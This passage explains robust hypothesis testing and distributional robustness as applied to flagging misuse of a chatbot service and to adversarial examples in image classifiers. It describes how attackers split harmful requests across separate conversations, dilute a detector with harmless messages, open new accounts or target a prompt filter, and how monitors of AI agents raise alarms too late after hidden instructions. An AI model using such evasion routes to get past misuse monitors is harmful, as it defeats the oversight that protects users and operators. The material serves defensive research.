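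Huber therefore replaced each of the two distributions with a neighbourhood, which here allows up to 1% of an account's messages to come from any source. The ordinary account looks most like an attacker's when that 1% is all telltale messages, which raises its telltale share from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The attacker's account looks most ordinary when that 1% is all routine messages, which raises its routine share from 50% to 50.5% and lowers its telltale share to 9.9%. Statisticians call these two the *least favourable distributions*. The ratio of the attacker's share to the ordinary account's share is then about 9 for telltale messages (9.9% to 1.1%) and 0.567 for routine ones (50.5% to 89.1%). The ratio for borderline messages stays the same because their share shrinks by the same proportion in both accounts.

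Clipping is therefore the usual ratio test applied to the two hardest cases, so it gives the best possible guarantee against the worst contamination. In the example, the service now needs at least three messages to flag an account, because two telltale messages bring the product only to about 81.

*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) adapts Huber's test so that the threshold can be set for a chosen rate of false alarms, which Huber did not explain how to do. If α is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging an ordinary account, the service flags an account when the product reaches 1/α. A threshold of 100 keeps this chance at or below 1%, however long the monitoring continues and however often somebody checks the result. The limit holds even if the contamination changes in response to earlier messages, as long as the distribution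 of each new message stays within ε of the ordinary one in total variation and the clipping is set for that neighbourhood.

Saha and Ramdas also require ε to be less than half the total variation distance between the two kinds of account. Otherwise an opponent who can replace messages could make an ordinary account and an attacker's account look exactly alike. The distance in the example is 0.4, so ε must be below 0.2.

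### How many messages the test needs

The test is weak with only one message. In the example, the worst-case chances of a false alarm and of a missed attacker add up to at least 61%, whatever rule the service uses. Ignoring the message and calling every account ordinary would give a sum of 100%. With 23 messages, the best rule brings the sum below 10%. A service that flags an account as soon as the product reaches 100 needs about ten messages on average to catch the least favourable attacker.

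*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies in general how contamination affects the number of observations needed to bring the two worst-case error probabilities to a total of at most 10%. If the clean distributions are a total variation distance D apart and ε is at most D/4, this number lies between about 1/D and 1/D², ignoring constant factors. For accounts that differ by 0.01, that is roughly 100 to 10,000 messages. An opponent who sees all the messages before corrupting some of them gains little. Up to constant factors, the test needs no more messages than it would against an opponent who has not seen them but has a slightly larger ε.

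They also found that a small change in ε can have a large effect. In one of their examples, a telltale type makes up a share 2ε of an attacker's messages and never occurs in ordinary ones, while the shares of two other types differ by at most 10ε. An opponent who can replace a share ε of the messages can make the telltale type equally common in both accounts, so it carries no information. An opponent who can replace only 0.9ε leaves a small difference. With ε at one in a million, their formulas imply that this 10% reduction in contamination cuts the number of messages needed by a factor of about 160.

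Guessing ε too low is more dangerous. If the service in this example designs its test for 0.9ε and the true figure is ε, there are contaminated ordinary accounts that the test becomes almost certain to attribute to attackers as it collects more messages. This is a serious weakness when attackers influence ε and have no reason to report it.

Describing the attackers is another difficulty, because the test above needs a distribution for their messages. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, remove this requirement. Their test needs only the ordinary distribution, a radius ε around it and a finite list of message types. It learns from an account's past messages what the alternative looks like, and uses that estimate to set clipped ratios for the next message. For small α, the expected number of messages before the test flags an account is about

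log(1/α) / Γ,

where Γ measures the evidence that each message provides on average. More exactly, Γ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average log-ratio of probabilities) between the account's distribution and any distribution within the radius. With α at 1% and Γ at 0.5, this gives about nine messages.

For a short history that figure is optimistic, because the test has to spend messages on learning. Saha and Ramdas prove that the expected loss of evidence after n messages of d types is at most

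log[(n + d − 1)! / (n! (d − 1)!)].

For three types and 100 messages this is about 8.5, while reaching the threshold takes only 4.6. The bound grows roughly in proportion to d, so the service could not treat every possible prompt as a separate type. It would first need a filter to sort prompts into a few types, and attackers could target the filter. An account also counts as ordinary by definition if its messages stay within the radius. With ε at 1%, somebody who sends one crafted prompt among every 200 ordinary messages can stay within that radius indefinitely.

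### Judging accounts instead of prompts

All these tests gain power by accumulating evidence from one source. This works well for deciding whether an account belongs to an attacker, since an account can produce hundreds of messages and a few odd ones should not be enough to flag it. The tests are poorly suited to a single prompt because the clipped ratio for one message is at most 9 in the example, so one message can never reach the threshold of 100. Passing the same prompt to ten filters would not supply ten observations in Huber's sense. His theory assumes that most observations are clean, and an attacker who wrote the prompt has influenced what all ten filters receive.

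There is a practical reason to look at accounts. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, split two harmful tasks into parts that looked harmless separately and gave them to nine models in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7% with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in a separate conversation. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase. Where the method works, a filter that checks one conversation at a time lacks the information it needs, because the harm comes from combining the parts.

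However, Isak and Dressman object to detectors that average over a user's history, because a patient attacker can hide a few important requests among many harmless ones. Huber's test is open to the same objection. In the example, four routine messages more than cancel one telltale message, since 0.567⁴ × 9.01 is about 0.93. The principle that a minority should not override the majority protects ordinary customers, but also an attacker whose harmful requests are a small minority. Huber noted that the discordant minority might be a prime source of information, though he was thinking of improving the statistical model.

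Isak and Dressman's own detector keeps a list of the harmful components that each user has obtained, and flags the user when the list covers a large enough share of a known attack. Harmless conversations cannot shorten the list, which solves the dilution problem, but the detector no longer has a lasting limit on false alarms. If an ordinary conversation has a 1% chance of adding a particular component, a user has a 95% chance of having it on the list after 300 conversations. Which method is better depends on whether the service's operator is more worried about patient attackers or about wrongly flagging its longest-standing users.

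Timing limits both methods. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on records of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. They checked whether a monitor's first warning came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. This interval had a median length of ten messages when the attacker had split a request into harmless-looking parts, and two when the attacker had hidden an instruction in material that the agent read. The monitors were good at telling harmful records of split requests from harmless ones, but poor at raising the alarm within the interval. A test that needs at least three messages is too slow for the typical hidden instruction, and a late alarm is of limited use because nobody can take back stolen data.

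An account-level test can still reduce the number of failures. Suppose the 1,000 crafted conversations in the earlier example come from 20 accounts with 50 conversations each, and the service closes each account after ten conversations. Failures then fall from about 1,001 to about 201. This lowers ε, but the prompt still works. An attacker can open a new account and send the prompt just once. The service then has only one message to judge, and the chatbot may already have answered it.

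## Small perturbations of every input as a distributional neighbourhood

A contamination neighbourhood limits how many inputs an opponent controls, but not what those inputs look like. In research on adversarial examples, the opponent can usually alter every input, but only slightly. This limit on the change to each input also defines a set of distributions around P, and the worst average loss over that set equals the adversarial risk.

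### An average of worst cases

The adversarial risk of a model f, its expected loss when the opponent makes the worst permitted change to every input, is

R_r(f) = E_{x∼P}[ sup_{d(x, x′) ≤ r} ℓ(f, x′) ],

where d measures the distance between two inputs and r is the furthest the opponent may move any of them. Setting r to zero gives the ordinary risk.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model fails only on inputs strictly between 0.50 and 0.51. Its ordinary risk is 0.01. An opponent who can move each input by up to r = 0.05 can push any input between 0.45 and 0.56 into the failing interval, so the adversarial risk is 0.11.

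Under contamination, the opponent needs only one failing input and gains nothing from having more, whereas adversarial risk depends on where the failures are. If we split the failing interval into ten pieces, each 0.001 wide, and spread them evenly between 0 and 1, the ordinary risk is still 0.01. But every input now has a failure within 0.05 of it, so the adversarial risk is 1.

### Distance between distributions

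The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) compares two distributions to two piles of sand. A *coupling* is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, which states how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Formally, it is a joint distribution γ of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. The *infinity-Wasserstein distance* is the longest move in the best such plan:

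W∞(P, Q) = inf_γ ess sup_{(x, x′)∼γ} d(x, x′).

The essential supremum, "ess sup", is the greatest distance between paired points, ignoring pairs of total probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains informally that Q is within r of P if we can produce Q by moving each point of P by at most r.

The infinity-Wasserstein distance can be tiny even when the total variation distance is as large as possible. Suppose we change each of a thousand photographs very slightly, so that no altered photograph matches any of the originals. The infinity-Wasserstein distance between the two collections is at most the largest of these changes, but their total variation distance is 1 because they have no photograph in common. A contamination neighbourhood of the original collection contains the altered one only if ε is 1, in which case it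 contains every distribution. If we instead replace one of the thousand photographs with something unrelated, the total variation distance is 0.001 but the infinity-Wasserstein distance is large.

### Proof of the equivalence

The equivalence is

E_{x∼P}[ sup_{d(x, x′) ≤ r} ℓ(f, x′) ] = sup_{Q: W∞(P, Q) ≤ r} E_{x∼Q}[ℓ(f, x)].

On the left side, the opponent sees each input and moves it, while on the right side the opponent replaces the whole distribution with a nearby one. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, show that neither side can exceed the other, so the two are equal.

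To see that the left side is no larger, let m(x) be the worst input within r of x. Replacing each x drawn from P with m(x) gives a distribution Q. The ordinary risk under Q equals the adversarial risk under P, since both average the same losses. Pairing each x with m(x) gives a plan that moves nothing further than r, so Q lies in the ball. In the interval example, m sends every point between 0.45 and 0.56 into the failing interval, which therefore has probability 0.11 under Q.

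For the other direction, take any Q in the ball, with a plan that pairs each x from P with an x′ at most r away. The loss at x′ is at most the greatest loss within r of x. Averaging both sides over all pairs gives that the risk under Q is at most the adversarial risk. This holds for every Q in the ball, so the supremum of the risk over the ball is also at most the adversarial risk.

The second argument skips a step, which is to show that some plan has no move longer than r. Because W∞ is an infimum, its definition guarantees only plans whose longest move is below r + 1/k, for every positive whole number k. Khim and Loh fill the gap by compactness, since a sequence of such plans has a subsequence that converges to a plan with no move longer than r. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a similar proof for an opponent who may also choose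 at random where to send each input. Randomness doesn't help the opponent, because the average loss over several destinations is never greater than the largest loss among them.

### Conditions on the loss

The proof assumes that the average of the worst losses exists and that the opponent's choices m(x) together define a proper distribution. Khim and Loh assume that the loss either changes continuously with the input or takes only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1.

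Probability theory assigns probabilities only to *measurable* sets, usually the Borel sets, which can be built from open sets in countably many steps. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) show that for any r above zero there is a Borel set of failures for which the set of inputs within r of it is not Borel, so the probability that the opponent can reach a failure is undefined. They report that ignoring this problem has led to some incorrect proofs in the theoretical literature, though it may be harmless in applied work.

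They fix this by extending P to a larger class of sets. The equivalence then holds for every Lebesgue measurable loss in ordinary d-dimensional space, and for every *upper semi-analytic* loss, a class that includes all Borel functions, in more general spaces. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, which rules out a sudden drop in loss at the edge of a failing region, some fixed rule for moving inputs achieves the worst case. The failing interval in the example has open ends, so its loss is not upper semicontinuous, but Pydi and Jog prove separately that a fixed rule is enough whenever the loss is 0 or 1 and the failures form a Borel set.

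None of this affects a real system. A digital image has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values, so the supremum is a maximum over a finite list and the equivalence holds for any loss. The same is true of prompts up to a fixed length, once someone has chosen a distance between them.

### The best classifier against this opponent

When f is a classifier, the loss also depends on the correct label, which the opponent cannot change. This convention assumes that every input within r of x has the same correct label as x, as Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) state in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. If r is too large for this to hold, adversarial risk penalises a classifier for errors it could not avoid.

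Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that inputs of one class always have the value 0 and those of the other always have the value 0.1. A classifier can separate them perfectly. But an opponent with r = 0.05 can move every input to 0.05, and then no classifier can do better than guessing. For two equally common classes with distributions P₀ and P₁, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is

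½(1 − D_r(P₀, P₁)),

where D_r is the smallest share of probability that must travel more than 2r to turn P₀ into P₁. The factor of 2 appears because the opponent can move both classes towards each other. In the example, D_r is 0 when r is 0.05, which gives a risk of ½. When r is 0.04, D_r is 1 and the risk is 0. With r at zero, D_r is the total variation distance.

Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper also shows that, in d-dimensional space, this lowest risk is the same whether the classifier or the perturbed distributions are chosen first. Some pair of distributions, one for each class and each within r of the original, is so hard to tell apart that a designer who saw the pair before choosing a classifier could not achieve a lower risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) interprets such a pair as an optimal attack. The pair is also the counterpart of the least favourable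 distributions in Huber's robust test, with an infinity-Wasserstein ball in place of a contamination neighbourhood.

The two cases have the same mathematical basis. Let v(A) be the largest probability that any distribution in a neighbourhood gives to the set A. Huber and Strassen's theory of robust tests requires that

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all sets A and B. They had shown that total variation neighbourhoods satisfy this condition, and Pydi and Jog prove the same for infinity-Wasserstein balls. Adversarial classification with two classes is therefore a robust hypothesis test in the classical sense. The result about the order of moves, however, concerns a designer who may assign any region of inputs to either class, and no actual neural network has that freedom.

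### Limits on average distance

Much of the literature on distributionally robust optimisation uses Wasserstein distances of finite order p, which limit an average distance instead of the greatest one:

W_p(P, Q) = inf_γ (E_{(x, x′)∼γ}[d(x, x′)^p])^{1/p}.

If no point moves further than r, then W_p is at most r, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. For any finite p, the W_p ball of radius r therefore contains the infinity-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so the worst-case risk over the W_p ball is at least as high.

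The difference can be large, because an opponent whose moves are limited only on average can leave most inputs alone and move the others further. In the interval example, an opponent with p = 1 and a radius of 0.05 can move every input within 0.224 of the failing interval into it. The worst risk is then about 0.46, compared with 0.11 when each move is limited to 0.05. At the same radius, the worst risk is 0.32 for p = 2 and 0.16 for p = 10.

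Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, give a formula for a finite set of test inputs and p = 1. If the radius r is small enough, the worst error rate is

(present error rate) + r/η,

where η is the distance from the nearest correctly classified input to a misclassified one. Suppose a classifier gets 2 of 100 test images wrong, and the most vulnerable of the other 98 is 0.5 away from an error. With r at 0.004, the worst error rate is 0.028. The opponent moves four-fifths of that one image's probability across the boundary and leaves the other images where they are. An opponent who may move each image by at most 0.004 cannot cause any new error.

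Khim and Loh conclude that training against a finite-order ball is relatively conservative when the concern is small changes to each input, at least if a classifier exists that handles such changes well. But a finite-order ball has an advantage when the designer knows P only through a sample. Suppose one input in a million comes from a cluster ten units away from all the others. A sample of a thousand will probably miss the cluster, and the infinity-Wasserstein distance between the sample and P is then at least 10, however well the sample matches P elsewhere. The cluster adds only about 0.00001 to the 1-Wasserstein distance.

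Models trained for low adversarial risk on a sample often do much worse on new data. Making r larger is a poor remedy, since the infinity-Wasserstein radius needed to cover sampling error is typically too large to be useful. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) therefore use both kinds of ball in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. They put a ball with p = 1 around the sample to allow for sampling error, and let the opponent move each input drawn from any distribution in that ball.

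### Divergences that only reweight

Another common family of neighbourhoods ignores distance between inputs altogether. A *φ-divergence* compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same input:

D_φ(Q, P) = E_{x∼P}[φ(q(x)/p(x))],

where q and p are the probabilities or densities of x under Q and P, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. This form applies when Q gives no probability to places where P gives none. Taking φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence.

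In both cases φ(s) grows faster than s, so the divergence is infinite if Q puts any probability where P has none. A ball of finite radius therefore contains only reweighted versions of P. An opponent can make some existing inputs more common and others rarer, but cannot introduce a new one. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that such balls leave out too many relevant distributions.

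This is a serious omission for crafted inputs. Suppose the designer tests the model from the interval example on ten inputs, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. None lies between 0.50 and 0.51, so the measured risk is zero, and reweighting the ten inputs cannot raise it. But an opponent who may move each input by 0.05 can move 0.55 into the failing interval, which raises the risk to 0.1. Slightly altered photographs are also new inputs, which reweighting the original photographs cannot produce.

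Some φ-divergences, such as total variation distance with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, allow new inputs because their φ grows only in proportion to s. But moving a point a short way changes the total variation distance as much as moving it to the other end of the input space. According to the survey, most work on total variation neighbourhoods adds a condition that excludes new inputs.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright see no strong theoretical connection between φ-divergences and adversarial training. They also report Hu and colleagues' finding that robust training with φ-divergences produces the same classifiers as ordinary training. Minimising the worst risk over a contamination neighbourhood has the same drawback.

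### Moving every input and replacing a few

Real data can suffer from small shifts and gross errors at once, and the *Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhood* covers both. It contains every distribution Q for which some plan moves at most a share ε of the probability further than r:

inf_γ Pr_{(x, x′)∼γ}[d(x, x′) > r] ≤ ε.

The classical Lévy–Prokhorov distance uses a single number for both limits. Strassen showed in 1965 that one can define it through plans of this kind. Huber and Strassen included Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhoods in their theory of robust tests.

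*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the distributions in the neighbourhood are exactly those an opponent can reach by first moving P to some P̃ with W∞(P, P̃) ≤ r, and then moving P̃ to some Q with TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ε.

Half of the proof shows that the two steps never lead outside the neighbourhood. The first step moves each point by at most r, and the second moves at most a share ε of the probability, so at most that share ends up more than r from where it started. The other half starts from a Q in the neighbourhood and a plan that moves at most a share ε further than r. Carrying out only the moves of length at most r gives P̃, which is within r of P. P̃ differs from Q only in the points whose longer moves were left out, and their share is at most ε.

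With ε at zero the neighbourhood is the infinity-Wasserstein ball, and with r at zero it is the total variation ball. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a model that fails on at least one input, the worst risk over the whole neighbourhood is

min(1, R_r(f) + ε).

The table applies this to models that fail in different places. P is uniform between 0 and 1, and r and ε are both 0.05. Inputs below 0 or above 1 are possible, but P never produces them.

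| Where the model fails | Ordinary risk | Every input moves by up to 0.05 | 5% of the probability moves anywhere | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Ten evenly spread intervals, each 0.001 wide | 0.01 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Only at 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Only at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model that fails only at 2 is safe from small changes, because a change of 0.05 cannot move any input from P to 2. But an opponent who can send arbitrary inputs will send a 2. Low adversarial risk therefore does not protect against inputs far from anything in P, and of the two limits, only contamination covers such inputs.

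Aolaritei and colleagues applied the neighbourhood to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee normally requires new data to resemble the old. They run every input and its label through a scoring function that returns a single number, so a shift among images becomes a shift among scores. The worst case is much easier to calculate for scores, and it determines how much larger the sets must be to keep the guarantee.

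### What the equivalence contributes

Robustness to worst-case perturbation is therefore a kind of distributional robustness. Pydi and Jog drew this conclusion in 2019, describing the opponent who moves inputs as a special case of one who changes the distribution. Others have since used the connection to prove results about adversarial training, which means training a model to have low adversarial risk.

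Tao and colleagues used it to connect attacks before and after training. In what they call a delusive attack, someone slightly alters the training inputs but leaves their labels correct, so that the resulting model does badly on clean data. Let P be the clean distribution and P̂ the altered one, with no input having moved further than r. Distance works in both directions, so P also lies within r of P̂. The risk on clean data is then no greater than the worst risk over the ball around P̂, which by the equivalence is the adversarial risk on the altered data:

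E_{x∼P}[ℓ(f, x)] ≤ E_{x∼P̂}[ sup_{d(x, x′) ≤ r} ℓ(f, x′) ].

The defender can calculate or estimate the right side of the bound without seeing the clean data. The bound no longer holds if the attacker moved inputs further than the defender's r. In experiments on standard image datasets, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy that such attacks had destroyed. Preparing for the worst future inputs can therefore also repair past damage, at least when that damage consists of small changes.

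Kim and Kwon (2026) used the distributional form in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* to study how an estimate of the lowest achievable adversarial risk varies from sample to sample. Under suitable conditions, the estimate's errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. Such results are the usual basis for confidence intervals in ordinary statistics.

### Choosing a distance and finding the worst input

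The equivalence holds for any distance, including useless ones, so a sceptic can still regard it as a formality. If the distance between any two different inputs is 1, an opponent with r below 1 cannot change the input, and both sides of the equation equal the ordinary risk. With r at 1, the opponent can replace any input with any other, and both sides equal the greatest loss on any input. The theorem is true in both cases, but a designer learns nothing new from it. It is informative for images because small changes in pixel values rarely alter what a picture shows. A theorem about distributions cannot show that some distance between prompts has a similar property.

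The radius also has to come from outside. It should be large enough to include the changes attackers make, but small enough that the correct answer stays the same. In the example with classes at 0 and 0.1, a radius of 0.05 or more fails the second requirement.

Even with a good distance and radius, one still has to find the worst input. This is easy for the linear classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, because each pixel contributes to the score separately. In a neural network the pixels interact, and the loss usually has many local peaks within the permitted distance. Trying only the two extreme shifts of each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit would mean testing about 10²³⁶ combinations. Khim and Loh therefore calculate an upper bound on the adversarial risk by letting the opponent choose a different perturbation for each path through the network. A real opponent must use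 the same altered image for all paths, so the true risk may be much lower than the bound. Kim and Kwon describe the usual theoretical model as a toy version of the problem, because it replaces neural networks with the set of all possible classifiers and uses a simpler loss.

A designer often knows the adversarial risk only within a range. If an automated search finds damaging changes for 30% of test images and a calculated upper bound is 80%, the adversarial risk on those images is between the two. Rewriting the risk as a worst case over distributions does not narrow the range, because finding the worst distribution requires finding the worst change to each image.

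## Random inputs compared with crafted inputs

Good results on random changes to an image don't guarantee good results on the worst change. In an image with thousands of pixels, almost every random change points in a fairly harmless direction, so developers still have to search for the worst one, even though random changes are easier to generate.

The difference also matters under contamination, where random inputs add their average loss but an opponent's inputs can add the maximum loss. Suppose 1% of inputs are contaminated (ε = 0.01) and the model fails on 1% of draws from a fixed distribution H. Contaminated inputs drawn from H then cause one failure in every 10,000 inputs overall, while inputs chosen by an opponent can cause one in every 100.

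### Random directions in many dimensions

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from the d coordinates of an input x and picks a label according to the score's sign. The boundary between the labels is flat. Let δ be the distance from x to this boundary. The shortest perturbation that crosses it runs parallel to w, at right angles to the boundary, and has length

δ = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Now suppose v is a unit vector chosen uniformly at random. Only v₁, the component of v parallel to w, changes the score, so reaching the boundary along v takes a perturbation of length δ/|v₁|. The squares of the d components of v add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square is 1/d on average. A typical |v₁| is therefore about 1/√d, and the random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one.

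A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 4,096, so the factor is 64. The factor varies a lot between directions, and along half of all random lines the boundary is more than 95δ away. A random perturbation of length 64δ crosses the boundary about 16% of the time, since it also has to point toward the boundary. At a length of 10δ, the chance is below one in ten billion.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) generalised this comparison to opponents who search only part of the space. The opponent receives m random directions and may use the worst combination of them. For a linear classifier, the shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the worst one overall. This estimate is loose for a single direction but close once m reaches a few hundred. The factor falls to about 10 when the opponent has 41 of the 4,096 directions,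 or 1%, and to 1 when the opponent has them all. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous if somebody has tuned the small remainder.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues needed a measure of curvature. For each point on the boundary, they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. They defined the curvature as one divided by the smallest of these balls' radii. If the boundary is flat enough, the √(d/m) rule still holds with slightly worse constants. For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, their condition requires the smallest radius to be at least 20,000δ.

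They could not check this demanding condition directly, but they tested the rule itself on four combinations of network and image dataset, with m between d/4 and d/100. On average, the measured lengths exceeded the prediction by at most 10%. For the larger photographs, √d was about 400. In one example, random noise strong enough to make the network label a cauliflower an "artichoke" was plainly visible, but a search over ten random directions needed much less noise.

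### What errors in noise imply

Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a classifier can withstand random noise even on an image very close to its boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that if a classifier makes even occasional errors on images with random noise added, there are probably errors very close to the original image.

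Suppose the noise adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Its component at right angles to a flat boundary is then also normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then μ = Φ(−δ/σ), and so

δ = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33σ away, while a typical noise vector is much longer, about σ√d. Ford and colleagues give the example of a small colour image with d = 3,072 coordinates and σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, but at a 1% error rate the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

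The table applies the formula to lower error rates in the same 3,072 dimensions.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 12 |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion less than triples the distance to the boundary. For the boundary to be as far away as a typical noisy copy, the error rate would have to fall to about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, which no test could confirm. A tester who tries a thousand noisy copies and sees no error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. That puts a flat boundary at least 2.75σ away, which is only a twentieth of the distance to a typical noisy copy.

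For neural networks the formula is only an approximation. For each of many test images, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those the formula gives for a flat boundary. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. For single images, the nearest error can also be closer than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the label "miniature poodle", and a search aimed at that label found it at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

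A related theorem needs no assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is μ and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, with exactly half of the copies that close. The theorem limits distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image, so a classifier could in principle be correct everywhere near the original and make all its errors further out. Ford and colleagues found a partial example in a classifier of handwritten digits, which adversarial training had made resistant to small changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

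The two papers do not contradict each other. A classifier that labels 99% of noisy copies correctly when the noise has length 5.54 looks robust because a random perturbation must be long to fool it. But its 1% error rate implies that the nearest error is close, and the nearest error matters more for security.

Noise is still useful as a quick screening test. Ford and colleagues ran it on several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy inputs. A defence that fails this test is suspect, although the digit classifier shows that it might still work. Passing is only weak evidence that a determined opponent could not find an input that fools the model.

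### Adversarial training and natural shifts

If errors under random noise and errors under attack are linked, training against attacks should also help with ordinary disturbances. Ford and colleagues found that it often does. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, adversarial training raised average accuracy, and it beat training on noise most clearly on blurred images. But it lowered accuracy on images altered by fog or changes in contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, the adversarially trained network was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

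Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offered a reason for some of these losses. They distinguish core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data. In pictures of camels, for instance, the sand usually found in the background is a spurious feature.

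A small example shows how adversarial training can favour the background. Suppose a model must predict a number y, and a core feature and a spurious feature both equal y in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each feature, and either choice gives perfect predictions on clean data. An opponent who can move the input by a distance of up to r can shift the first model's prediction by r but the second's by only 0.71r, because the movement has to be divided between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. If the spurious feature later changes sign, that model predicts zero for every input.

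The result depends on how we limit the opponent. If the opponent can change each feature separately by up to r, it can shift both models' predictions by r, and adversarial training favors neither model. Adversarial training again favors using the spurious feature if that feature varies on a larger scale. For example, if the feature equals 3y, a model can rely on it alone with a weight of ⅓, and the opponent can then shift the prediction by only r/3.

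Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten were trained on perturbations with a limit on their total length, and ten on perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test used images of birds against backgrounds that did or did not match their usual habitat. All ten networks trained with the total-length limit lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did, as did six of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit.

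Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, which could explain a general decline. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided accuracy on shifted images by accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio stayed roughly constant for noise, blur and similar corruptions, but fell for ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles in people's homes. The difference supports their explanation, since corruptions leave an object in its usual setting and ObjectNet does not.

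Later work has mostly confirmed the trade-off but found it to be less general. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. It also found that pre-training on more data made models considerably more robust to natural shifts. A survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), reports that adversarial training is harmful only for certain shifted datasets.

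Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when the trade-off should appear in a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Training on perturbed data lowers accuracy after a shift when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and easier to tell apart than the core feature. Small changes to each feature separately can improve that accuracy if the correlation is moderate or the core feature is easier to tell apart. Their experiments used only artificial data because there is no good way to measure how easy each feature is to tell apart in real photographs.

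The trade-off also appears in CLIP, a newer kind of model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the original CLIP with two adversarially fine-tuned versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on captioned images from the web. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. The shifted images come from four datasets, including ObjectNet, and the attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

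| Model | ImageNet | Shifted images | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8 | 41.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 61.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuned on web images | 52.4 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 20.6 |

The version trained on ImageNet became slightly better on unaltered ImageNet pictures but lost nine points on the shifted ones, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the drop. Its accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 33.3% to 21.5%. But part of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself. Xing and colleagues note that fine-tuning CLIP even on clean images makes it generalise less well, and the table has no version fine-tuned without attacks.

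Both fine-tuned models did far better than the original under attack, even on shifted images, but clearly worse on shifted images without an attack. A developer therefore has to test for natural shifts and for attacks separately.

### Many attempts at the same request

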